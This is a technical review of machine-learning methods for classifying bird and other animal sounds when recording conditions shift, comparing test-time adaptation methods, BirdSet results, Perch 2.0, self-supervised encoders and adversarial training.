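Boudiaf and colleagues tested how much the separate outputs mattered by running the methods on the single-bird version of their test and making the probabilities add up to 1. The accuracies below are in % and include NOTELA, their own method.

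| | Pennsylvania | Hawai'i | New York | Sierra Nevada | Caples Creek | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.4 | 24.0 | 33.5 | 29.9 | 15.4 | 19.6 |
| AdaBN | 30.9 | 13.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| TENT | 74.3 | 29.9 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 93.1 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 33.7 | 24.0 |
| DUST | 62.9 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 49.8 | 34.8 | 32.7 |
| Dropout Student | 44.6 | 56.1 | 49.4 | 62.5 | 39.3 | 27.7 |
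| NOTELA | 90.5 | 29.1 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 32.5 |

Pseudo-labelling now helped in every region and doubled the accuracy in Hawai'i, so the separate outputs were probably a large part of its problem. TENT improved in Pennsylvania and Hawai'i but still collapsed in the other four regions, so the separate outputs were only part of its problem. A network can also minimise entropy by confidently predicting the same species for every clip, which would fit accuracies of about 5%.

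AdaBN reduced performance in all six regions. The form of the network's outputs could not have caused this, because AdaBN does not use the network's predictions.

### NOTELA: using similar clips as evidence

NOTELA (noisy student teacher with Laplacian adjustment) extends Dropout Student. Boudiaf and colleagues reasoned that even when a network is unsure which species a clip contains, it may still give clips of the same species similar embeddings. NOTELA therefore combines the network's prediction for a clip with its predictions for the clip's neighbours:

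yᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/α) ⊙ exp((λ/α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the new pseudo-label for clip i, and pᵢ holds the network's current probabilities of yes and no for each species. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ∝ means rescaling each yes-and-no pair to add up to 1. The weight wᵢⱼ is above zero only if clips i and j are each among the other's k nearest neighbours, and the weights make the sum an average over those neighbours. The setting α controls how soft the pseudo-labels are, and λ controls how much the neighbours influence them. Boudiaf and colleagues kept λ equal to α to have one fewer setting to tune.

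Suppose both are 1 and the network gives a species a probability of 0.40 in some clip. The pseudo-label then depends on the neighbours' average:

| Neighbours' average probability | Calculation for "yes" | Calculation for "no" | New pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 × e^0.90 = 0.98 | 0.60 × e^0.10 = 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 × e^0.30 = 0.54 | 0.60 × e^0.70 = 1.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 × e^0.10 = 0.44 | 0.60 × e^0.90 = 1.48 | 0.23 |

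Neighbours with confident predictions can change an uncertain negative prediction to a positive one. But in the second row, where the neighbours' predictions are also uncertain, the probability falls. The neighbours alone would therefore not stop probabilities from drifting towards zero in a region where nearly all of the network's predictions are uncertain.

An ablation, in which Boudiaf and colleagues removed one component at a time, agrees with this. The results are for the High Sierra:

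| | mAP | cmAP |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.8 | 46.9 |
| NOTELA without dropout | 61.3 | 33.3 |
| NOTELA without soft pseudo-labels | 72.1 | 49.4 |
| NOTELA without neighbours | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| Full NOTELA | 78.1 | 54.4 |

Without dropout noise, NOTELA does worse than no adaptation. Using neighbours adds only 1.1 points of mAP in the tuning region. They seem to help more in the six test regions, since NOTELA beat Dropout Student there by 2.5 to 12.8 points. NOTELA's scores also stayed steady as adaptation continued, so choosing when to stop mattered less.

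NOTELA raised mAP in all six test regions, and the average rose from 51.2 to 61.6. In Hawai'i, mAP rose from 51.8 to 65.5. Average cmAP, which weights rare and common species equally, rose less, from 36.1 to 40.5. Common species probably gain more because they supply more clips to learn from.

The single-label results are less consistent. Boudiaf and colleagues write that NOTELA is best in four of the six regions, but their table shows it ahead in three: the Sierra Nevada, Caples Creek and New York. DUST is 0.2 points better in Colombia. In Hawai'i, NOTELA reached only 29.1%, compared with 56.1% for Dropout Student. Boudiaf and colleagues also developed NOTELA in response to other methods' failures on these bird recordings, so a test on soundscapes from elsewhere would be stronger evidence.

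### Failures on images and text

Adaptation can also fail on images. On ImageNet-Sketch, pseudo-labelling cut accuracy from 21.7% to 2.0%, a larger relative loss than in Hawai'i, while TENT raised it from 21.7% to 27.6%.

The choice of tuning data may explain much of this. For the image tests, Boudiaf and colleagues chose settings using three ImageNet-C corruptions (contrast, glass blur and snow). CIFAR-10-C contains the same corruptions, and pseudo-labelling scored highest there. Sketches differ from photographs in other ways. The birdsong results were similar, in that settings chosen on recordings from the High Sierra worked in Pennsylvania but failed in Hawai'i.

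Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, also applied SHOT to text, using the toxic comments in CivilComments. The lowest accuracy for any group fell from 55.4% to 13.9%.

Boudiaf and colleagues suggest that methods developed for images may become too specialised for further progress to carry over to other kinds of data. They acknowledge that their bird task also differs from the usual image tests in its class imbalance, the size of the shift and the number of correct labels per clip, and that they can't tell which difference matters. The results on sketches better support a narrower conclusion, that success on corrupted copies of familiar photographs doesn't reliably predict success under larger shifts, in images as well as in sound. NOTELA, although developed for birdsong, had the best scores on two image benchmarks, ImageNet-Sketch (30.9%) and ImageNet-R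 (33.0%).

### Later results on bird recordings

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the effects of recording conditions from the embedding. Their method, TACT, makes altered copies of each clip, for example by randomly changing the spectrogram's colours to imitate a different microphone gain. It then finds the directions e₁ to eₘ in which the copies' embeddings vary most, and subtracts them from the clip's embedding z:

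ẑ = z − Σ (z · eᵢ) eᵢ

If z is (6, 4) and the copies differ only in the first number, trimming z gives (0, 4). TACT trims the classifier's weight vectors in the same way.

On a bird dataset with 724 test clips, TACT raised macro F1 from 22.7 to 31.1. The best of the ten existing methods reached 27.4, and TENT reached 23.2. TENT did not lower the score, probably because the network was a vision transformer, which normalises each input separately and has no training averages to replace.

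These scores are biased upwards because Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings by its results on the test data. For TACT they searched up to 128 combinations, which is a lot for 724 clips. Their theory also assumes that the features that determine the label are as common in the test data as in training, yet they list bird population as one of the differences in this dataset.

Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, also beat TENT, using a modified version of a method called CoNMix. They added noises such as a running tap to the recordings, so the test is controlled, and they didn't change the mix of classes.

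The most encouraging results come from BirdCLEF, whose organisers have supplied unlabelled soundscapes since 2024. That year, Lasseck's *Improving Bird Recognition using Pseudo-Labeled Recordings from the Target Location* reported a significant improvement from several rounds of pseudo-labelling. *Overview of BirdCLEF+ 2025*, by the organisers Cañas, Kahl and colleagues, concluded from competitors' write-ups that training on pseudo-labels had been key to accuracy.

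Sydorskyi and Gonçalves, who placed second, measured the effect in *Tackling Domain Shift in Bird Audio Classification via Transfer Learning*. They averaged the predictions of eight networks on 116,712 five-second clips from the Magdalena Valley in Colombia, then discarded clips on which no species reached a probability of 0.5, which left 19,405 for the first round. For one type of network, ROC-AUC on the main hidden test set rose from 0.889 to 0.906 after one round and 0.909 after two, then fell to 0.907 after the third.

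Several things may explain why pseudo-labelling was safer here than in Hawai'i. Sydorskyi and Gonçalves kept the original labelled recordings in the training mix, so their method isn't source-free. They also combined several networks and had to distinguish only 206 species and other animal groups, chosen for the region. And they could use the competition's public scores to check their performance on labelled soundscapes, which an ecologist at a new site could not do. Their own validation recordings were a poor substitute, since the correlation between validation and public scores was −0.13 among models with public scores above 0.9.

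A much simpler step helped nearly as much as two rounds of pseudo-labelling. Sydorskyi and Gonçalves multiplied each clip's probability for a species by the highest probability for that species anywhere in the same one-minute recording. A bird that calls clearly once is likely to be the source of fainter calls nearby. The multiplication raised the score from 0.909 to 0.924 without any further training. All their soundscapes came from one area, and they warn that the system may do worse elsewhere.

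Work from September 2026 also combines unlabelled recordings with labelled ones. *Unlabeled Echoes* (2026) trains a model on bat calls, returning to the full labelled set after every ten small batches of unlabelled calls. It gradually increases the weight of the pseudo-labels so that early mistakes count for less. *MAST* (2026) repeatedly trains a sound detector on its own predictions and a limited number of expert labels, and reports more robust detection under changes of site and time in rainforest and Mediterranean recordings. The detector only identifies whether and where a target sound occurs, which is easier than choosing among thousands of species.

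A different strategy is to make the network more robust before anyone deploys it, for example by adversarial training.

### Wildlife cameras, where even labels may not be enough

*WildFit* (2024) describes a system for wildlife cameras that fine-tunes a model on the device as conditions change. The system trains the model on artificial images that take account of the camera's background. The paper reports that this works for changes of both place and time.

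A larger study, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026), suggests that adaptation can do harm even with correct labels. The researchers collected photographs from 546 cameras and divided each camera's record into periods of about a month. They started with BioCLIP 2, a model that can recognise more than 800,000 species without further training. After each period, they fine-tuned it on all the labelled photographs so far and tested it on the next period.

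Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the original model's accuracy on every camera in a sample of 20, from an average of 75.8% to 53.2%. Two species typically supplied about 71% of a camera's photographs, so the model had little chance to learn the others. The mix of species and the background also changed from one period to the next.

Gentler fine-tuning reversed the drop in average accuracy, bringing it to 82.2%. Jeon, Tian and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights and corrected the training loss for class imbalance. The adapted model was still worse than the original on five of the 20 cameras.

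Because adaptation sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, they also tested two rules for deciding in advance when to update a model. One was based on the model's confidence and the other on image features, and neither did much better than guessing.

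## Learned representations of animal sound since 2023

If a network already performs well on soundscapes, adaptation has less to improve. Since BIRB appeared, researchers have trained networks on more recordings and more kinds of animal, and with new objectives. Many of the scores for comparing these networks come from BirdSet, the benchmark by Rauch and colleagues.

### BirdSet: classification in place of retrieval

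BirdSet, published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides more than 6,800 hours of training audio in 528,434 Xeno-Canto recordings of 9,734 species. It uses the Pennsylvania soundscapes for validation. Six of its seven test sets are the soundscapes from BIRB's other regions, and the seventh is a small set from Europe.

In BIRB, a model receives a few examples of a bird and has to find more. In BirdSet, a network uses its own classification layer to output a probability for every species in each five-second segment, and the program then drops the outputs for species that don't occur in the test set. This makes BirdSet easier to use. Rauch and colleagues point out that BIRB leaves researchers to process the data and define their own queries, which makes studies hard to compare.

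BirdSet does not test generalisation to novel classes, because the training data include every test species. Each model also benefits from a list of exactly which local species call in the recordings. An ecologist could draw up a similar list from a field guide, but it would include species that never call during the recording.

To make focal recordings more like soundscapes, Rauch and colleagues added background noise to half of the training clips and often laid one clip over another, combining their labels. They also replaced 7.5% of the examples with audio without birds.

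### Training on all species or only the local ones

Rauch and colleagues trained five types of network in three ways: on all 9,734 species, on the 409 species in the test sets, and separately for each region on the species found there. The table shows the average cmAP of four of the five network types over the seven test sets.

| Network | All species | 409 test species | One region's species |
|---|---|---|---|
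| EfficientNet | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AST | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The transformers AST (pretrained on AudioSet) and wav2vec 2.0 (pretrained on human speech) did better the more species they learned, which fits the conclusion of Rauch and colleagues that broad training generally helps. The two convolutional networks don't fit it well, since EfficientNet did worst when it learned every species and ConvNeXt scored about the same each time. (ConvNeXt's seven regional scores in the last column average 0.35, not the reported 0.37.) For the convolutional networks, the main advantage of learning every species may be convenience, since one network then serves every region.

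Scores differ far more between sites than between training sets. The ConvNeXt trained on all species has a ROC-AUC of 0.72 in Peru and 0.93 in the north-eastern United States. Rauch and colleagues attribute the low scores in Peru and Hawai'i to overlapping song and local background noise.

The share of segments without any bird may matter too. The New York set has about one label for every four segments, while the Peru set has about one per segment. Many of New York's negatives must contain no birds, so these are easier to rank below a true call than segments full of other species. This can't be the whole explanation, because the European set has nearly ten labels per segment and ConvNeXt still scores 0.92 there.

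BirdSet's average gives each test set equal weight, so the European set's 563 segments (about 47 minutes of audio) count as much as the New York set's 285 hours.

### How Perch 2.0 is trained

Perch 1.0 is the Google bird classifier that Rauch and colleagues compared with their own networks. In August 2025, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google described its successor in *Perch 2.0*.

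They trained it on 1,542,778 labelled recordings, of which 896,255 came from Xeno-Canto and 571,698 from iNaturalist, another citizen-science site. The rest came from a Berlin animal sound archive and from FSD50K, a collection of general sounds. The labels cover 14,597 species and 198 other kinds of sound. About 89% of the recordings are of birds. The team removed all bat recordings because bat calls are too high-pitched for the spectrograms.

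Training takes place in two phases. In the first, each step works as follows:

1. A program picks a random five-second window from a recording.
2. It usually mixes this window with one or two windows from other recordings.
3. It turns the mixture into a spectrogram with 500 time steps and 128 frequency bands.
4. An EfficientNet with 12 million parameters converts the spectrogram into an embedding of 1,536 numbers.
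5. Three separate output layers make predictions, and the program adjusts the model to reduce their errors.

If the windows are xᵢ and their random weights are wᵢ, the mixture is

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the denominator is 0.72, so the two clips are scaled to 0.83 and 0.55 of their original amplitude. The squares of these scaling factors add to 1, which keeps the mixture about as loud as a single clip. Perch 2.0 gives both species equal weight in the labels, since a faint bird is just as present as a loud one, whereas ordinary mixing methods would also weight the labels by 0.6 and 0.4. The method imitates the overlapping song in soundscapes.

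One of the three output layers is an ordinary linear classifier. Another compares parts of the spectrogram with four learned prototypes for each class and uses the best match, so it can respond to a short, localised call that averaging over the whole clip would dilute.

The third output layer predicts which of more than 1.5 million recordings a window came from. Two windows from the same recording might not overlap, so the network must find something they share. Van Merriënboer and colleagues describe this as self-supervision, because it needs no species labels, but also as classification with extremely fine labels. The task risks teaching the network to recognise the microphone or a nearby stream. However, the automatic search for good settings gave the task some weight in the first phase, which suggests that it helped on the validation data.

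The second phase adds self-distillation, in which the prototype classifier's predictions become extra targets for the linear classifier. Suppose a file is labelled "wood thrush", but one random window contains only a cardinal. The prototype classifier may give the cardinal a high probability, and the linear classifier can learn from that as well as from the label. In the final model, this phase uses neither mixing nor source prediction.

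Van Merriënboer and colleagues suspect that self-distillation reduces the harm from wrong labels. This would explain why random windows worked as well as BIRB's method of picking the loudest moments, with a BirdSet ROC-AUC of 0.908 against 0.907. Self-distillation had a modest effect on the overall score, which was already 0.902 after the first phase.

Choosing the settings took hundreds of training runs and used 19 datasets. The tests included classifying soundscapes, searching from a single example, and training linear classifiers on 16 examples per class. None of BirdSet's seven test sets was among the 19.

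### Perch 2.0 and Bird-MAE on BirdSet

*Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* introduces Bird-MAE, a masked autoencoder. Like AudioMAE, it is pretrained without labels, but on bird recordings. AudioProtoPNet combines a ConvNeXt with a prototype classifier.

| Model | ROC-AUC | cmAP | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 1.0 | 0.839 | 0.356 | 0.613 |
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.896 | 0.423 | 0.623 |
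| Bird-MAE, frozen, with trained prototypes | 0.886 | 0.409 | 0.521 |
| Bird-MAE, fine-tuned | 0.886 | 0.440 | 0.601 |
| Perch 2.0 | 0.908 | 0.431 | 0.665 |

Perch 2.0 improved on Perch 1.0 by 0.069 in ROC-AUC, which means that the average share of negatives ranked above a true call fell from about 16% to 9%. The gain was largest in Hawai'i, where the score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Peru remained the hardest region at 0.79. Its lead over AudioProtoPNet is only 0.012, so researchers had already made most of this progress with other methods.

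In Colombia and Costa Rica, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.66 with the older model to 0.56 with the newer one, even though ROC-AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95. An ecologist there who wants one species name per segment might still prefer the older model.

Bird-MAE scores higher than Perch 2.0 on cmAP, by 0.440 to 0.431. The *Perch 2.0* paper notes that Bird-MAE's developers chose its settings on the High Sierra recordings, which are one of the seven test sets. Without that region, Bird-MAE still leads, averaging about 0.42 across the other six to Perch 2.0's 0.41. Bird-MAE is well ahead in Peru (0.35 to 0.23), while Perch 2.0 is ahead in Hawai'i (0.38 to 0.30) and New York.

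The comparison is also uneven because Bird-MAE's best score comes from fine-tuning the entire network with labels, while Perch 2.0 made its predictions without any further training. Bird-MAE's cmAP dropped to 0.409 when its network was kept frozen. Fine-tuning also requires recomputing any stored embeddings.

### Other animals

BEANS has 12 tasks, with sounds from birds, mammals, frogs and insects. Models classify clips in some tasks and detect sounds within longer recordings in others. Van Merriënboer and colleagues froze Perch 2.0 and trained small classifiers on its embeddings. One model they compared it with was the self-supervised encoder from *AVES* (2022), which uses a method developed for human speech.

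| Model | Method | Accuracy on classification tasks | Average precision on detection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVES | Fine-tuned | 0.817 | 0.398 |
| Perch 1.0 | Linear probe | 0.809 | 0.353 |
| Perch 2.0 | Linear probe | 0.838 | 0.415 |
| Perch 2.0 | Prototype probe | 0.840 | 0.502 |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on fixed embeddings. Replacing it with prototypes raised the detection score by 0.087, more than switching from Perch 1.0 to Perch 2.0 did with a linear probe. Studies that use different probes are therefore hard to compare.

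BEANS is also a weaker test of Perch 2.0 than BirdSet is, because van Merriënboer and colleagues used most of the BEANS datasets to choose the model's settings.

Newer data may explain much of the improvement on BEANS. Van Merriënboer and colleagues also trained a network of Perch 1.0's design using only a more recent copy of Xeno-Canto and no prototype classifier. With a linear probe, it scored 0.837 on classification and 0.398 on detection, close to Perch 2.0's 0.838 and 0.415. They don't report a BirdSet score for this network, so Perch 2.0's methods could still matter more on soundscapes.

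Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, tried the model on sounds far from its training data. Its few whale and dolphin recordings were mostly made above water with phones. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 4 to 32 labelled recordings per class and repeated each test five times. These are some of the ROC-AUC scores with 16 recordings per class:

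| Model | Killer whale populations | Humpback or killer whale | Pacific baleen whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 2.0 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.924 |
| BirdNET 2.3 | 0.933 | 0.991 | 0.924 |
| Perch 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.905 |
| AVES | 0.879 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Google's whale model | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.917 |

Perch 2.0 and BirdNET beat Google's whale model on all three tasks, even though the whale model had trained on much of the baleen whale data. Perch 1.0, which had trained only on birds, beat the whale model on two. Burns and colleagues suggest that telling thousands of similar species apart forces a network to represent fine acoustic detail. Birds and marine mammals also produce sound by similar physical mechanisms, which might help.

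The whale model's own classification layer scored 0.612 at telling humpbacks from killer whales. A new linear classifier, trained on the model's embeddings with a few local labels, scored 0.954. Burns and colleagues think the original layer may have overfitted to a particular microphone. If so, the embeddings still contained the information needed to distinguish the species.

These results are limited as tests of distribution shift. Burns and colleagues split the labelled recordings at random, so training and test examples could come from the same underwater microphone. The killer whale data come from several providers, so a classifier might partly distinguish populations by the equipment that recorded them. The same tasks were also used in selecting Perch 2.0, so its narrow lead over BirdNET is weak evidence that it is better.

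Insects are a counterexample. *Decoding Insect Song* (2026) reports that its specialist model for grasshoppers, crickets and their relatives beat Perch 2.0 on field recordings, both with and without local labels. Only about 4% of Perch 2.0's training recordings are of insects.

### Species labels or self-supervision

In computer vision and language, the leading models often learn first from huge amounts of unlabelled data. Van Merriënboer and colleagues argue that animal sound is different, and that well-tuned supervised models are hard to beat. They tried several self-supervised methods themselves and could not consistently outperform supervision. Their explanation has several parts:

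- Self-supervised learning needs a lot of data. DINOv2, a strong vision model, learned from 142 million images, roughly 100 times as many examples as Xeno-Canto and iNaturalist provide.
- It depends on altering the inputs in ways that preserve what matters. Researchers know how to do this for photographs, but perhaps not yet for animal calls.
- Labels are plentiful. Work on images suggests that supervised models become hard to beat once there are hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.
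- The labels are unusually detailed, because many species differ only slightly.

They tested the last point by merging the Xeno-Canto species into broader groups, retraining the network after each merge, and measuring how well linear probes did on BEANS.

| Number of classes in training | Accuracy on classification tasks | Average precision on detection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,906 | 0.837 | 0.398 |
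| 2,398 | 0.820 | 0.389 |
| 249 | 0.761 | 0.318 |
| 41 | 0.608 | 0.217 |

Detailed labels clearly help, but most of the benefit comes before the last step, from 2,398 groups to individual species, which added less than 0.02 to either score. The experiment explains why supervision works well, but it doesn't show that supervision works better than self-supervision, because it included no self-supervised network.

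Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication with machine learning, compared 19 models on 26 datasets in *What Matters for Bioacoustic Encoding* (2025). It recommends a different approach, with self-supervised training followed by supervised training, using a mixture of animal and general audio. Its supervised models were strong at classifying species but weaker at harder tasks such as detection in soundscapes, where self-supervised models performed better.

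| | Perch 2.0 | Earth Species Project's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Species labels throughout, with source prediction and self-distillation | Self-supervised, then supervised |
| Animal recordings | Xeno-Canto, iNaturalist and the Berlin archive | The same three, plus a collection of marine mammal sounds |
| General audio | FSD50K, about 3% of the recordings | AudioSet |
| Tests | BirdSet, BEANS, whales and reefs | Species classification, detection, telling individuals apart, and finding the call types of a species |

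The two approaches are similar in that both use species labels and some general audio, and Perch 2.0 also has a self-supervised task in its first phase. The disagreement is over whether a separate training stage without labels is worthwhile.

The published scores don't settle whether supervised or self-supervised encoders are better. Perch 2.0 has its best BirdSet result with its own prototype classifier, while Earth Species Project tested the encoders with a linear probe on the last layer, according to *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (2026), which retests several of them with more elaborate probes. The choice of probe could favour one type of encoder. A linear probe suits a supervised network, whose last layer feeds a linear classifier during training, whereas a self-supervised network may hold useful information in earlier layers.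 On BirdSet, Perch 2.0 is ahead of Bird-MAE on ROC-AUC but behind it on cmAP.

The evidence for including general audio is better. Earth Species Project trained the same small EfficientNet with and without AudioSet, and the version with it did better on almost every measure. *Masked Autoencoders with Limited Data* (2026) found a larger effect in self-supervised pretraining. With the same number of training samples, a masked autoencoder reached 60.2% accuracy on iNatSounds, a set of iNaturalist recordings, when pretrained on AudioSet, but only 49.0% when pretrained on iNatSounds itself. The paper suggests that wildlife recordings contain too much silence and noise for this kind of training.

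This can be reconciled with BIRB, where embeddings from general audio were close to chance at finding bird species, because BIRB used those embeddings without further training on birds. General audio can be a good starting point for learning about birds even when it is a poor substitute for training on them. *Comparing Self-Supervised Learning Models Pre-Trained on Human Speech and Animal Vocalizations* (Sarkar and Magimai.-Doss, 2025) also found that the source of unlabelled sound mattered little. On three animal datasets, models pretrained on animal sounds were only marginally better than models pretrained on speech. Without labels, a network probably learns general features of sound that are not specific to one species.

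A fair test would train one network design on the same recordings with and without the training stage that uses unlabelled audio, give both versions the same probes, and score them on soundscapes from new sites.

### Whether larger networks help

In BIRB, large networks almost always did worse than smaller versions of the same design. Rauch and colleagues, by contrast, found in BirdSet that their more complex networks did better when trained on all species, and they suggest that future research should prioritise large models.

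Their evidence is weak. ConvNeXt has 97.5 million parameters and the EfficientNet trained on all species has 19 million, yet their ROC-AUC scores were 0.85 and 0.84. The two models also differ in design, so size may not explain even that difference. An EfficientNet trained on only the 409 test species also scored 0.85 and matched ConvNeXt's cmAP, with 7.1 million parameters according to DBD-research-group's *BirdSet Leaderboard*. BIRB's comparison isolates the effect of size better because it varied size within a design, although it covered only two designs.

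Part of the disagreement could come from when training stops. Rauch and colleagues found that their large networks soon began to overfit the focal recordings, and they kept the version with the lowest error on the Pennsylvania soundscapes. A large network could lose its advantage if it trains for too long. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for BIRB's result.

Perch 2.0 beat the much larger ConvNeXt by nearly 0.06 in ROC-AUC, although its embedding network had grown only from 7.8 million to 12 million parameters. It also had almost three times as many training recordings and a different training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. In the whale study, an AVES-type encoder with 315 million parameters scored 0.865 on killer whale populations, against 0.879 for one with 94 million.

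Published parameter counts for Perch 2.0 differ, probably because some include the prototype classifier. Burns and colleagues list 101.8 million parameters. The classifier has four prototypes for each of 14,795 classes, with 1,536 numbers per prototype, or about 91 million in total. Anyone who needs only the embeddings can leave these out.

### Training on worst-case changes

Van Merriënboer and colleagues mix real recordings to prepare a network for soundscapes. Another method is to calculate the small change to each clip that would most increase the network's error, and train the network to withstand it. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, first released in 2025.

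For a spectrogram x, a program looks for a change δ that increases the network's error as much as possible, while no value in the spectrogram changes by more than a limit ε. Training then minimises

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) loss(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalises the network when its predictions for the altered clip differ from those for the original, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program also disturbs the network's weights during training, which favours solutions that don't depend on exact weight values.

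The researchers trained a separate model for each BirdSet region and chose ε on the Pennsylvania data. They also tried a version in which δ changes the embedding as much as possible instead of the predictions. These are the cmAP scores for the first version:

| | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
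| New York | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Hawai'i | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of seven test sets | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The version that targets the embedding helped less, averaging 0.39 and 0.41. On the Pennsylvania soundscapes, which were used for tuning, the gains were about 0.09 and 0.10, two to three times the average gain in the test regions.

The result is more encouraging than the one from photographs, where Taori and colleagues found almost no connection between resistance to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps most when the shift is large. They used Perch 2.0's embeddings to estimate the size of the shift for each region, and found that its rank correlation with the gains was 0.43 for the version in the table and 0.75 for the other. With only seven regions, neither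 correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, and Hawai'i hardly gained.

AudioProtoPNet averages 0.42 after adversarial training, close to Perch 2.0's 0.43, but it scores higher in Peru (0.32 to 0.23) and lower in Hawai'i (0.25 to 0.38). Adding adversarial training to Perch 2.0's method would be an obvious next experiment.

### Results from 2026

The *BirdSet Leaderboard* is a poor guide to current rankings. In March 2025 it listed only BirdSet's own networks and Perch 1.0. *MetaPerch* (July 2026) still treats Perch 2.0 as the best model on BirdSet by ROC-AUC. The MetaPerch model learns from recordings' metadata as well as their sound. Van Merriënboer and colleagues had already proposed this idea, suggesting time of day, season and location as extra training targets. MetaPerch is simpler than Perch 2.0, and its ROC-AUC is 0.002 lower.

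LAMSADE's *BirdCLEF+ 2026* sets out the rules of the 2026 BirdCLEF competition, which used soundscapes from the Pantanal. Entries had to give a probability for each of 234 species in every five-second window and run within 90 minutes on an ordinary processor. The score was ROC-AUC averaged over species. Unusually, experts had labelled some of the training soundscapes.

*Can Tokens Compete?* (2026) describes an entry that combines a frozen Perch 2.0 with a separately trained sound-detection network. The entry fits small classifiers to Perch 2.0's outputs using about an hour of labelled soundscapes, then adjusts the predictions for site and time of day. It scored 0.936 on the final test but placed only 1,894th, which shows that many competitors could now build a good system. The score isn't comparable with Perch 2.0's 0.908 on BirdSet, because the competitors had labelled audio from the test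 region, while Perch 2.0 had none from BirdSet's test sites.

The entry by gcol33, in *BirdCLEF+ 2026*, also uses Perch embeddings, as part of a system that other competitors had shared. It scored 0.001 higher than the entry from *Can Tokens Compete?* on the public part of the test data, which competitors could see during the contest (0.932 against 0.931). It scored 0.019 lower on the private part, a different sample of soundscapes that decided the ranking (0.917 against 0.936). Lu and Tsai (2026) report in *What Moves, and What Misleads, the BirdCLEF+ 2026 Leaderboard* that their system, which placed 13th, averages six convolutional networks.
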